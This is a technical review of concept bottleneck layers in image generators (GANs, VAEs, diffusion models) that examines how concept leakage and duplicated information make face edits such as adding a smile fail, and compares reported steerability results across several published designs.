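Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a pair of networks on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, the other turned the map back into a photograph, and the training loss penalised any difference between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals, even though a map leaves out details needed to reproduce a photograph exactly. For example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the reconstruction, although the roof looked plain grey on the map. The first network had learned to store the missing detail in faint variations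 of the map's pixels.

That code was also fragile. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, imperceptible to people, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression of the map destroyed the reconstruction. Overwriting a concept's value can similarly damage any other information it encodes. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a channel to the map's three colour channels so that the networks could store the extra information there instead of in the visible picture. An unlabelled channel serves the same purpose in a concept bottleneck, but when Mahinpei and colleagues added one to a classifier, its labelled concepts still leaked.

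### Other places to store the same information

The size of a score is only one of the places where a generator can store extra information. Another is an embedding. Ismail and colleagues give each concept two embeddings, w⁺ for when it is present and w⁻ for when it is absent. The layer computes both from the internal state and mixes them using the predicted probability p:

w = p·w⁺ + (1 − p)·w⁻

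The concept loss trains p to be accurate, but doesn't limit what else the embeddings contain. Even if p were exactly 1 for every smiling face, w⁺ could still differ between faces with dark hair and faces with light hair. Rounding p to 0 or 1 wouldn't prevent this.

Parisini and colleagues examined the same kind of layer in classifiers. As they raised the weight on the concept loss, the leaked information disappeared from the probabilities, but the embeddings gained information about other concepts. They also cite earlier experiments on bird photographs in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged, so the embeddings must have supplied the missing information.

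Information about one concept can also end up in the slots of the others. Suppose the value for "mouth open" is slightly higher when the person is smiling. If the user changes only "smiling", the decoder still receives a "mouth open" value typical of a neutral face, which counteracts the edit. Parisini and colleagues suggest that such duplication may help a classifier, though, because it can still find the right label when it gets one concept wrong.

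The unlabelled channel usually has the most capacity, and if it can encode everything the named concepts leave out, it can also encode a copy of the information about the smile.

### A smile stored twice

In the next example the smile slot is binary and always correct. It holds +1 for a smiling face and −1 for any other, so it has no leakage at all. But the unlabelled channel contains a copy of the same value, and the decoder adds the two, giving the copy three times the weight:

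total = smile value + 3 × copy

The decoder draws a smile if the total is above zero. An ordinary smiling face has a total of 1 + 3 = 4, and an unsmiling one has −1 − 3 = −4. Suppose the user changes the smile value of an unsmiling face from −1 to +1. The copy in the channel remains at −1, so the total rises from −4 to only 1 − 3 = −2, and the face still does not smile.

The slot and its copy always have the same value during training, so weights of 1 and 3 give exactly the same pictures as weights of 3 and 1, or of 4 and 0. The edit works only if the slot has the larger weight, but the reconstruction loss is the same whether it does or not. If the slot is sometimes wrong and the copy is not, a larger weight on the copy lowers the loss.

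Binary concepts prevent the change of hair colour in the earlier example, because a slot that holds only the correct 0 or 1 cannot also encode hair colour. They don't fix the missing smile here, because the slot is already binary. The unlabelled channel removes the incentive to encode hair colour in the smile score, but it also lets the model store the smile both there and in the channel.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2023) proposes two tests that would expose the duplicate. They were developed for classifiers with an unlabelled channel, called the residual. The first test replaces a picture's concept values with those of another random picture. In the example above, this would never change whether the face smiles, which shows that the decoder in effect ignores the slot. The second test replaces the contents of the channel.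 This would add or remove the smile in about half of the faces, although the channel is supposed to contain everything except the named concepts.

Preventing the duplicate is harder. Ismail and colleagues discourage such overlap with an orthogonality loss, which pushes the channel's embedding towards a right angle with each concept's. But Zabounidis and colleagues point out that penalties on correlation, like the concept whitening tried in classifiers, can miss nonlinear relationships. For instance, the channel might randomly hold +2 or −2 for smiling faces and +1 or −1 for the others. Its correlation with the smile would be zero, yet the number's absolute value would always show whether the face was smiling. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore also tested a penalty on mutual information, which is zero only if the concepts and the channel are independent.

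Even complete independence does not make an edit safe. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* with a small construction that also works for faces. Let 1 stand for "smiling" and for "light hair", and 0 for their opposites. The channel records whether the two values match (0) or differ (1), rather than the hair colour itself. The decoder can recover the hair colour from the smile value and the channel together. A dark-haired, unsmiling face has a smile value of 0 and a channel value of 0. If the user sets the smile to 1, the channel still indicates a match, so the decoder draws light hair.

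The result is the same unwanted change as in the first example, even though every value is binary. Smile and channel are also statistically independent when the two hair colours are equally common, so a penalty on mutual information would have nothing to correct. Verghese and colleagues use the construction to show that correcting a wrong concept can increase a model's prediction error by any amount. This proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. There is no particular reason to expect a generator to learn this code instead of simply recording the hair colour, but both codes give the same pictures in training, so the reconstruction loss does not prevent it.

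### Values and combinations absent from training

An edit can also fail because it gives the decoder an input unlike anything in its training. With a soft slot, a user whose edit produced no smile might try a larger value. In the example with the duplicate, a smile value of 4 would give a total of 4 − 3 = 1, and the face would smile. But a real decoder is not a simple sum, and its response to a value four times the largest it received in training is hard to predict. Values inside the usual range can cause the same problem. Someone who wants half a smile might set the score in the hair example to 0.5, but that decoder never received a score between 0.10 and 0.90.

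With a binary slot, the decoder has seen both 0 and 1 many times, but an edit can still create an unfamiliar combination of values. Verghese and colleagues argue that a model learns how its concepts and its unlabelled channel normally occur together, and that an edit breaks this pattern by changing one and leaving the other fixed. They add that changing only one of several related concepts can have the same effect, even when the concept list is complete and there is no unlabelled channel. A user who sets "bald" to 1 while "wavy hair" is also 1 has asked for a face that no training photograph contains. A bad picture in that case may be only weak evidence of leakage. For this reason, Balaji, Kumar and Varshney (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks*, also tested edits that lead only to combinations found in their data.

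Verghese and colleagues used bird photographs to test the effect of incomplete corrections. They trained classifiers with soft concepts and an unlabelled channel on 80 sets of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. One version of the model had an extra training term that rewarded accurate predictions once all 50 concepts were correct. Its average loss was slightly lower after all the corrections than before any of them, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting value at some point. These increases were small, with a worst case that averaged 0.0054.

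A face editor may be more exposed to this problem than a classifier, because asking for a smile on an unsmiling face moves the concept away from the model's other information about the photograph. Correcting a classifier moves the concept towards what the photograph shows, and therefore towards that information.

Verghese and colleagues reduced the harm by adding another training term, which penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept increases its loss. The share of orders with a harmful step fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in loss fell to 0.0004. The same penalty is hard to apply to a generator's edits, because calculating the loss requires a correct answer, and the training data rarely include a second photograph of the same person in which only the smile differs.

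## The first concept bottleneck generative models

Ismail and colleagues presented the concept bottleneck generative model at a workshop in 2023 and published the full paper in 2024. GlanceNets had already combined a concept layer with a VAE in 2022, but the new layer also worked with GANs and diffusion models. It usually steered all three types of model better than the standard methods did, although most edits still failed.

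### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, had designed the layer for classifiers with incomplete concept sets. The layer passes on an embedding for each concept instead of a single number. In the tests on photographs, each embedding had 16 numbers. An embedding can carry information that the concept's label lacks, so the design deliberately permits leakage.

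They compared this layer with a hybrid of the same total size that has one number per concept and an unlabelled channel. Both classifiers were accurate, but correcting the concepts had little effect on the hybrid's accuracy and a strong effect on the embedding model's.

That response came partly from interventions during training, when the program replaced each predicted probability with the true label in a random quarter of cases. Embedding models trained without these interventions responded less to later corrections.

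### From internal state to picture

The generator's version of the layer works in six steps, here for k concepts and embeddings of m numbers:

1. The first part of the generator produces its internal state, h.
2. For each concept i, a small network computes the "present" embedding w_i⁺ and the "absent" embedding w_i⁻ from h.
3. A second network takes both embeddings and predicts the probability ĉ_i that the concept is present.
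4. The layer mixes the embeddings in that proportion: w_i = ĉ_i·w_i⁺ + (1 − ĉ_i)·w_i⁻.
5. A further network computes the unlabelled embedding, w_(k+1), also from h.
6. The layer joins all k + 1 embeddings into one list of m(k + 1) numbers, from which the rest of the generator makes the picture.

With eight concepts and 16 numbers per embedding, the list has 144 numbers, and 16 of them belong to the unlabelled channel.

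An intervention replaces only the probability. Suppose the layer gives a face a 0.1 probability of smiling, so the smile embedding is 0.1·w⁺ + 0.9·w⁻. If the user sets the probability to 1, the embedding becomes w⁺. The intervention doesn't change w⁺, the other concepts or the unlabelled embedding.

The same scheme extends to properties with several possible values, such as hair colour. Each value gets its own embedding, and the layer mixes the embeddings, weighted by the probability of each value. Ismail and colleagues found that this worked better when they pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1, closer to the true labels. This was an early sign that making concept probabilities more nearly binary might help a generator.

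### The training loss

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

L_total = L_task + α·L_con + β·L_orth

L_task is the generator's ordinary loss, L_con is the concept loss, and α and β are weights. For each picture, the orthogonality loss L_orth takes the average

(1/k) · Σ_i |cos(w_i, w_(k+1))|

and adds up the results over the batch of pictures in a training step. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

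The labels affect training only through the concept loss, so a picture without labels can still contribute to the other two loss terms. When the researchers labelled about 20% of the training pictures, steering their GAN worked as well as it did with all of them labelled.

### The steering test

The researchers tested the models on faces from CelebA and on bird photographs. They trained classifiers to recognise each concept, and required accuracy of at least 98% on real photographs the classifiers had not seen. They then generated pictures at random and kept the latent vectors of 1,000 pictures in which the classifier found the concept absent. They switched the concept on, generated the pictures again from the same latent vectors, and counted how often the classifier now found the concept.

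The baselines were generators that take the requested concepts as an extra input. CGAN and CVAE are the standard versions for GANs and VAEs. ACGAN also trains its discriminator to recognise the concepts. For diffusion models, classifier guidance uses a classifier to push each denoising step towards the requested concept, while classifier-free guidance compares the model's predictions with and without the request.

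| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGAN | 5.4% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| ACGAN | 18.5% | 9.2% | 1.2% |
| GAN with concept layer (CB-GAN) | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion, classifier-free guidance | 2.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Diffusion, classifier guidance | 2.1% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Diffusion with concept layer (CB-Diffusion) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
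| CVAE | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| VAE with concept layer (CB-VAE) | 10.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% |

The concept layer had the highest average score in every comparison, and its scores hardly fell when the number of face concepts rose from 8 to 40. Ismail and colleagues describe the improvement as up to tenfold, but such multiples depend on very low baselines. For VAEs on birds, for example, the score rose from 1.2% to 10.7%. Later researchers could not reproduce the results.

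Each of the eight face concepts is true of roughly half of the photographs, so a generator that drew a new random face regardless of the request would produce the requested concept about half of the time. All the scores for these concepts are far lower because each edit starts from the latent vector of a face that lacks the concept, and in most cases that vector evidently still determined the result.

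CB-GAN's success rate also varied widely between concepts. It succeeded in 53.7% of edits for "male", 30.5% for "wavy hair" and 25.8% for "smiling", but in only 9.8% for "high cheekbones" and 8.2% for "mouth open". ACGAN did better on the last two, with 11.8% and 13.5%. Without "male", CB-GAN averaged 18.6% over the other four concepts, compared with 12.0% for ACGAN.

CB-GAN also lost its lead over ACGAN when the researchers changed several concepts at once. CB-GAN led by 29.3% to 7.5% with one concept, but ACGAN led by 40.6% to 32.9% with four and by 55.0% to 36.0% with five. This may be because some of these concepts tend to occur together, so a request for a smile, an open mouth and high cheekbones is more consistent than a request for a smile alone. If so, the extra consistency helped ACGAN much more than it helped CB-GAN.

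### Checks by eye

In another test, the researchers changed "male" and "smiling" in 50 random faces from CB-VAE, judged by eye whether the pictures matched the request, and found 87% agreement. According to the classifiers, only 14.3% of CB-VAE's edits for "male" and 19.4% of those for "smiling" succeeded.

Some of the 50 faces may already have had the requested property, but that would explain only part of the difference. If half of the faces matched from the start and the rest changed at the rates the classifiers measured, agreement would be about 57% for "male" and 60% for "smiling". The researchers presumably knew what each edit was supposed to do, which may have made them judge the results generously. The classifiers may also have been too strict, since they were trained on real photographs and VAE images are often blurry.

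For larger models, the researchers showed good examples but reported no success rates. They edited 1,024-by-1,024-pixel faces with StyleGAN2, a more advanced GAN, and changed the artistic style of pictures with a diffusion model that had 155 concepts. In one experiment, they swapped the training labels of the painters Thomas Kinkade and Van Gogh. When they then requested one painter's style, the diffusion model produced the other's. Its concept slots therefore influenced the picture, at least for these two styles.

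### Image quality and the effect of each part

The concept layer barely affected the quality of ordinary samples. The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures after an image-recognition network has processed them, with lower scores being better. On CelebA, adding the layer changed the FID from 9.0 to 9.1 for StyleGAN2, from 9.1 to 9.3 for the diffusion model, and from 8.4 to 8.2 for the VAE. These scores are for random samples, and edited pictures could be worse.

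CB-GAN's steerability fell from 25.6% to 19.9% without the orthogonality loss, to 16.5% without the unlabelled embedding, and to 11.0% without the concept loss.

The 11.0% is a useful baseline. Without the concept loss, nothing in training connects the "smiling" slot with smiles, so setting it to 1 changes the image arbitrarily. These arbitrary changes still produced the requested concept more often than ACGAN did (9.2%), even though ACGAN used labels. Some of the full model's successes may also be accidental, although it might respond differently to such changes.

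The result for the unlabelled embedding is harder to interpret. Removing it lowered steerability by 9.1 percentage points, even though the decoder could no longer follow any second copy of the smile stored there. Information about the pose and background may have moved into the concept embeddings, which would be leakage. But the FID also rose to 44.1, and a classifier may fail to recognise a smile in a poor image.

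### How the layer can resist an edit

Setting ĉ_i to 1 changes how the two embeddings are weighted but not the embeddings themselves. Both still depend on the whole internal state h, and for an unsmiling person h represents an unsmiling face. If w⁺ contains information about that person's hair colour, that information remains after the edit.

*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) gives a clear example with CelebA classifiers. The label combined eight yes-or-no attributes, giving 256 classes, but the concept layer included only six of the attributes. Once a user supplies the true values of all six, four classes remain possible. At that point, a model whose label predictor had learned from true concepts alone was right 29.4% of the time. An embedding model was right 48.1% of the time, and a version with more intensive practice interventions was right 70.0% of the time. The extra accuracy must have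 come from information about the two missing attributes, which remained in the embeddings after the user overwrote every concept.

In a face editor, using an embedding makes a smile edit less likely to change the hair by accident. If hair colour leaks into a single smile score, overwriting the score erases that information, while an embedding can keep it through the edit. However, w⁺ can also preserve the original expression in this way.

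A small invented example shows how. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and both w⁺ and w⁻ are +2 for a smiling face and −2 for any other. The layer adds them and converts the sum to a probability with the S-shaped function, which gives 0.98 for smiling faces and 0.02 for the rest. For an unsmiling face, the mixture is

ĉ·(−2) + (1 − ĉ)·(−2) = −2

whatever the value of ĉ. The probabilities are accurate and the decoder can reconstruct every smile from the mixture, so neither the concept loss nor the task loss penalises this arrangement. But an edit does nothing at all. Practice interventions would not prevent it either, because they set ĉ to the correct value, and that leaves the mixture unchanged.

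Something like this could develop in a real generator. When ĉ is close to 0, w⁺ hardly contributes to the mixture, so the reconstruction loss has little influence on what w⁺ contains for unsmiling faces. But the concept loss is lower when w⁺ helps reveal that the smile is absent.

In this example, a user would be wrong to read a concept's probability in the layer as a measure of its importance to the picture, which is how Ismail and colleagues treat it. The probability of a smile is 0.98 for a smiling face, but the picture would be the same with any other probability.

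The unlabelled embedding is another possible obstacle, because a zero cosine similarity does not make it independent of the concepts. Let s be +1 for a smiling face and −1 for any other, and suppose that the smile embedding is (s, 0) and the unlabelled embedding is (0, s). The two are at right angles for every face, so the orthogonality loss is zero, but either one is enough to tell whether the face is smiling. The loss misses this because cosine similarity compares directions within one picture, and statistical dependence is a relationship across many pictures. Even a penalty on ordinary correlation would detect this copy.

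The orthogonality loss also does not address overlap between named concepts, because Ismail and colleagues intended it only to separate those concepts from the unlabelled embedding. The "mouth open" embedding can therefore still counteract a requested smile.

In classifiers, such embeddings hold much extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained an embedding model on 28 of the bird concepts, then used a linear model to predict the remaining concepts from its embeddings. The predictions were 94.3% accurate on average, compared with 91.8% for the hybrid. Many bird markings are rare, so always answering "absent" would also often be right. The researchers also estimated how much information the layer retained about the input. The estimate kept rising during training in both the embedding model and the hybrid, while models with one number per concept tended to discard information.

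### Whether leakage explains the failed edits

Ismail and colleagues name leakage as a limitation of their model and write that it hampers steerability. In their tests, about three in four edits failed for CB-GAN on the eight face concepts, and more than four in five failed for CB-VAE and CB-Diffusion. But they did not measure how much extra information the embeddings held, or whether asking for a smile also changed the hair. Steerability dropped without the orthogonality loss, which was meant to reduce overlap. This fits their explanation, but the evidence is indirect because they did not measure the overlap with and without the loss.

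Edits can also fail without leakage. In the example with +2 and −2, no edit works even though the embeddings contain only the information in the smile label.

A lack of interventions during training is another possible cause. Ismail and colleagues adopted the embedding layer but describe no such interventions. Parisini and colleagues note that embedding classifiers trained without them typically respond only mildly to corrections, and suggest that the two embeddings may only weakly encode whether the concept is present.

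More leakage also does not always make a classifier harder to correct. *Learning to Receive Help* measured how much each concept's embedding revealed about other concepts. The version with intensive practice had higher leakage scores than the ordinary embedding model on four of five tasks, and it also gained more from corrections. However, Parisini and colleagues found that this measure gives scores well above zero even for hard models without leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports that several designs that allow leakage respond to interventions at least as well as stricter ones. It argues that the information about each concept has to stay in a known place in the layer so that an intervention can replace it.

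These results come from true corrections, whereas a face edit is more like a wrong one, such as telling a classifier that an unsmiling person is smiling. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested wrong corrections, and the embedding model lost little accuracy after a few of them. They suggest that the embedding for the wrong value still contains useful information about the right label. This makes a classifier more robust, but in a generator the same effect would keep the face from smiling.

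The version with intensive intervention training was much less robust to wrong corrections. A few of them sharply reduced its accuracy, even though it had more leakage than the ordinary embedding model on most tasks. Training can therefore make a classifier's concept layer follow an intervention even when the layer still carries a lot of other information. Similar training on edits that contradict the original picture might help a generator, although the training data rarely show the correct result of such an edit.

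A change to the embeddings could help to separate the explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that noisy photographs reduced the accuracy of embedding classifiers even after a user had corrected every concept. Classifiers with one number per concept recovered fully, because the corrections replaced everything in the layer. Their remedy gives each concept two fixed embeddings, which are the same for every picture, and adds a part specific to the picture:

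w⁺ = fixed embedding + (1 − H(ĉ)) · picture-specific part

H(ĉ) is the uncertainty of the predicted probability ĉ, in bits. It is 1 when ĉ is 0.5, which removes the picture-specific part, and close to 0 when ĉ is near 0 or 1.

In a face generator, one could remove the picture-specific part during an edit, so that every face receives the same embedding for "smiling". If many more edits then succeeded, the information in w⁺ would be a likely cause of the failures. If they still failed, the next candidates would be the unlabelled embedding and the other concepts. Ismail and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their results do not identify the cause.

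## Bottlenecks added to pretrained generators

In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Akshay Kulkarni and four colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, inserted a concept layer into a pretrained generator and trained only that layer, leaving the generator unchanged. For StyleGAN2, the layer has 1.6 million trainable parameters, compared with 24.8 million in the design of Ismail and colleagues. Kulkarni and colleagues also made edits part of the training, which Ismail and colleagues do not describe doing.

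### An autoencoder inside a frozen generator

The researchers split the generator in two. The first part, g₁, turns the noise z into an internal state w, and the second part, g₂, turns w into a picture. Between them sits a small autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress their input and rebuild it:

c = E(w), w′ = D(c), picture = g₂(w′)

The encoder E produces the concept layer c, which holds an unlabelled channel and two logits for each yes-or-no concept. The decoder D rebuilds the internal state from c.

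Training needs no photographs, because the frozen generator supplies the pictures. It needs no hand labelling of those pictures either, because a separate model M labels them. M can be a classifier trained on labelled photographs or CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text and needs only the name of each concept. The training loss has five parts:

- The latent reconstruction loss penalises differences between w and w′.
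- The image reconstruction loss penalises differences between the pictures made from w and from w′.
- The concept loss penalises disagreement between the concept logits and M's labels.
- The intervened concept loss penalises an edited picture in which M does not find the requested concept.
- The intervened cyclic loss passes the edited internal state through E again and penalises concept values that don't match the edit.

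### Training on edited concepts

To edit a concept, the program swaps its two logits. If an unsmiling face has a logit of −2 for "smiling" and +2 for "not smiling", the edit changes them to +2 and −2. The user therefore doesn't have to choose the new values, and they stay within the range that E normally produces.

The intervened concept loss discourages the decoder from relying on a second copy of the smile in the unlabelled channel. In the earlier invented example, the decoder added the smile value to three times the copy, and reconstruction was equally good with the weights swapped. Suppose training switches the smile value of an unsmiling face from −1 to +1 and leaves the copy at −1. With weights of 1 and 3, the total is −2, so the face doesn't smile and the loss is high. Swapping the weights gives +2, so the face smiles, and training now favours this decoder. The copy can remain, though,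 because the edit works as long as the smile value has more weight than the copy.

Training on edits does much less to preserve details without a label. Hair colour was not among the eight concepts used in the CelebA experiments, so neither intervention loss would directly penalise a change to it. Swapping logits can even make this problem worse. A swap turns a probability of 0.01 into 0.99 and 0.10 into 0.90. In the earlier example of a smile score that also encoded hair colour, swapping would change the hair colour of all four kinds of face, whereas setting the score to 1 or 0 changed it in two.

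The researchers measured how much the losses matter by removing the image reconstruction loss and the two intervention losses. On StyleGAN2 with labels from CLIP, adding all three raised steerability from 6.5% to 20.6%. With labels from trained classifiers, the more detailed results were:

| Losses added to the basic two | Concept accuracy | Steerability | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
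| None | 85.4% | 33.4% | 15.2 |
| Image reconstruction | 83.4% | 38.7% | 11.3 |
| Image reconstruction and intervened concept | 83.2% | 38.8% | 12.7 |
| Image reconstruction and intervened cyclic | 86.5% | 37.0% | 18.6 |
| All three | 86.0% | 40.3% | 9.5 |

Most of the gain in steerability came from the image reconstruction loss, which involves no edits. The two intervention losses together added only 1.6 percentage points. Either the decoder was not relying much on a copy of the concepts in the unlabelled channel, or these losses did little to reduce that reliance. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not measure how much information about the named concepts the channel contained.

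They looked at the pictures that most strongly activated some of the channel's neurons. One neuron responded to earrings and another to sunglasses, neither of which was on the concept list. The channel is meant to carry this kind of information, but two neurons are little evidence of what the others respond to.

### Searching for an edit

The researchers also edited pictures without using D. This optimization-based edit leaves the concept layer alone and looks for a small change δ to the internal state that makes E report the requested concept. The program starts from a random δ and repeats one step up to 50 times:

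δ ← clip(δ − a · sign(gradient of the loss), −ε, ε)

Here the loss measures how far E(w + δ) is from the requested concept, a is the step size, and "clip" keeps every entry of δ between −ε and ε. The generator then makes the picture directly from w + δ. The method comes from adversarial attacks, which change an input slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer.

Most experiments used an ε of 0.1. A larger ε made more edits succeed but lowered image quality. The search adds little time. Using 50 steps raised the time for a batch of 64 StyleGAN2 images from 170 to 226 milliseconds, and 10 steps worked about as well.

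The search uses only E, so the concept controller omits the other half of the autoencoder. It is a network that predicts concepts from w, and every edit is a search. Balaji and colleagues later applied the controller to a molecule generator.

### How often the edits worked

On CelebA with a GAN, steerability was 47.3% for direct edits through the autoencoder, 61.1% for optimized edits with the same autoencoder, and 51.1% for the controller. Ismail and colleagues had reported 25.6%. The averages are not quite comparable, because the new ones cover both adding and removing each of the eight concepts, while the older test only added them. The researchers therefore also compared the five concepts for which Ismail and colleagues had published separate figures. They report that they could not reproduce Ismail and colleagues' 2024 results, so they used the published numbers for that design.

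| Generator and edit | High cheekbones | Male | Mouth open | Smiling | Wavy hair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, 2024 design | 9.8% | 53.7% | 8.2% | 25.8% | 30.5% | 25.6% |
| GAN, autoencoder | 48.1% | 35.0% | 51.3% | 64.5% | 27.6% | 45.3% |
| GAN, autoencoder with search | 66.0% | 72.3% | 81.3% | 67.3% | 38.1% | 65.0% |
| GAN, controller | 50.9% | 54.8% | 78.5% | 53.8% | 23.4% | 52.3% |
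| Diffusion, 2024 design | 11.7% | 14.8% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| Diffusion, autoencoder | 15.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.8% | 21.0% | 28.2% |
| Diffusion, autoencoder with search | 51.3% | 51.4% | 73.5% | 58.8% | 45.4% | 56.1% |
| Diffusion, controller | 61.9% | 42.6% | 63.3% | 64.0% | 65.9% | 59.5% |

*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* describes the improvements as consistent across all concepts, which is true of optimized edits with the autoencoder. On the GAN, however, direct edits did worse than the published 2024 figures for "male" and "wavy hair", and the controller did worse for "wavy hair". Direct edits on the GAN also depended on the choice of layer, reaching 47.3% with the autoencoder near the middle of the generator but only 27.1% near the output, although E recognised the concepts reasonably well in every position. A concept can therefore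 be recognisable at a layer where changing it no longer has much effect.

In the diffusion model, the autoencoder was active only in the later part of denoising, from step 400 of 1,000 down to 0, because the images before that are too noisy for E to recognise concepts. Much of a face's layout may already be fixed by step 400. This could partly explain why direct edits worked less often than they did on the GAN, although the search worked well under the same restriction.

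On StyleGAN2, which produces much sharper faces, 40.3% of direct edits succeeded when M was a set of trained classifiers. When M was CLIP adapted with a few labelled examples, 21.5% of direct edits and 38.7% of optimized edits succeeded. Training with 40 concepts instead of 8 made almost no difference on the 8 shared concepts.

The researchers acknowledge that an edit from "not smiling" to "smiling" could also change the hair colour and still count as a success, and that they had no easy way to detect this automatically. Their examples include such unintended changes. The hairstyle changed slightly in some of the diffusion model's failed edits, and hair or skin colour sometimes changed when they pushed the concept values of other faces beyond the usual edit. Unrelated random faces would score about 50%, so a score of 47.3% or 61.1% is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the original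 face survived. The limit on δ presumably preserves much of it, but the score doesn't measure this.

A study with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk has the same gap. To check the automatic measures of concept accuracy and steerability, the researchers showed each worker ten pictures at a time and asked them to click on the ones that matched a concept, such as "smiling". This is a better check than researchers judging their own edits by eye, but the workers did not compare each edited picture with its original, so they couldn't report that the hair had changed.

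### Edits that bypass the bottleneck

Direct and optimized edits with the autoencoder use the same E and the same frozen generator, yet the optimized edits succeeded more often for every concept in the table. The generator could therefore produce the requested concept from a nearby internal state, so many of the direct edits must have failed because of D or the way the edit changed D's input. Leakage is one explanation, since D may have relied on information about the original expression in the unlabelled channel or in the other concepts.

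Another explanation is that the search has more freedom. A direct edit changes only the value for "smiling", but the search can change any number in w and adjust the change to each face. If opening the mouth raises E's confidence that the face is smiling, the search may open the mouth. Since the score ignores side effects, this freedom can only improve the search's result. A fairer comparison would count how many other properties each method changed, but the researchers did not publish one.

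The success of the search also weakens the case for calling the system a bottleneck. In a direct edit, the picture comes from the values in c, which at least constrain what the generator draws, whereas in an optimized edit it comes from w + δ, and c is only a measurement of it. The controller is then in effect a classifier attached to the generator. Because no decoder uses its concept values, leakage in them cannot spoil an edit in the way described earlier, but reading them also does not tell a user what the picture was made from. That may not matter to someone who only wants to edit faces, but concept bottlenecks were originally meant to make the output depend on concepts that a person can inspect.

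Searching against a classifier can also fail because the search can satisfy the classifier without changing the output as intended. In the face experiments, such failures would lower the score, because it is measured on the finished picture. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) found that, in text generators with a concept bottleneck, searching for an internal code that satisfied the concept classifiers failed silently. On the same trained models, a small network that predicted the average code for the requested labels worked better and needed no search.

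### Sparse autoencoders with named concepts

A later design replaces most of the unlabelled channel with units that people can often name. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rewrite a network's internal state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, in the hope that each one represents a single recognisable feature. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, examined a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 neurons, trained on the internal states of CLIP's image network.

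They gave every neuron two scores. The interpretability score measured how closely the neuron's activity across many pictures matched a named concept. For the steerability score, they set the neuron to a high value, gave the resulting picture to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and measured how similar its one-word answer was to the neuron's concept. Only 18.8% of neurons were above average on both scores. Another 19.9% were above average on interpretability but not on steerability, so a neuron can track a concept well and still have little effect on the output. The autoencoder also had no neuron for many concepts that a user might want, including 27% of one list of 4,729 concepts.

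Kulkarni and colleagues removed the neurons with the lowest combined scores, kept about 30,000, and added a concept bottleneck for the concepts that these did not cover:

rebuilt state = contribution of retained neurons + contribution of named concepts + constant

Only the five most active named concepts contribute for each input. The retained neurons stay frozen, while three losses train the new part. One penalizes reconstruction error, one trains the encoder to match CLIP's labels, and one trains the decoder so that the encoder can recover those labels from the rebuilt state. The reconstruction loss also trains the concept encoder, and the encoder passes on continuous values, so training still encourages it to store extra information in them.

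For LLaVA, the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Neurons | Interpretability | Steerability, all other neurons at zero | Steerability, starting from a white picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Named concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |

The named concepts were the easiest to interpret but steered slightly less well than the retained neurons. This comparison puts the named concepts at a disadvantage, because the researchers had chosen the retained neurons partly for their steerability and had given the bottleneck only the concepts those neurons did not cover, which they describe as harder to learn. Still, a concept bottleneck without a sparse autoencoder showed the same pattern, scoring higher than the full design on interpretability (0.308) but lower on steerability (0.238 and 0.232).

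These tests are easier than editing a face because, with all other neurons at zero or only a white picture as the starting point, there is no original expression to counteract the edit. Even so, success depended heavily on the model that received the edited state. Across 1,329 concepts steered in both LLaVA and UnCLIP, a model that generates pictures from CLIP's internal state, the correlation between the two sets of steerability scores was only 0.06, so a concept's score in one model was almost no guide to its score in the other. The overall gain from the new design was also much smaller in UnCLIP (about 2%) than in this version of LLaVA (about 27%). The researchers used somewhat different versions of CLIP for the two models, which may explain part of the difference in results.

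### A design without an unlabelled channel

CoBELa goes further and removes both the unlabelled channel and the bottleneck's decoder. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) presented its first version, which works with a frozen StyleGAN2, in *CoCo-Bot*. They argue that a channel with no human-readable meaning makes it hard to ensure that an edit has a clear and reliable effect. In *EnCoBo*, a revision of the same paper, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) add that an autoencoder's decoder is also opaque.

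The design uses an energy function, which assigns a number to each possible internal state v, with lower numbers for more likely states. The total energy is a sum with one term for each concept:

total energy = Σ_k weight_k × energy_k(v)

To generate a face, the program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes v in the direction that lowers the total energy. StyleGAN2 then turns the resulting v into a picture. Generation is therefore a search over internal states, like the optimized edits. The program can also start from noise and a list of requested concepts, so it isn't limited to existing inputs, a restriction that Martínez-García and colleagues criticise.

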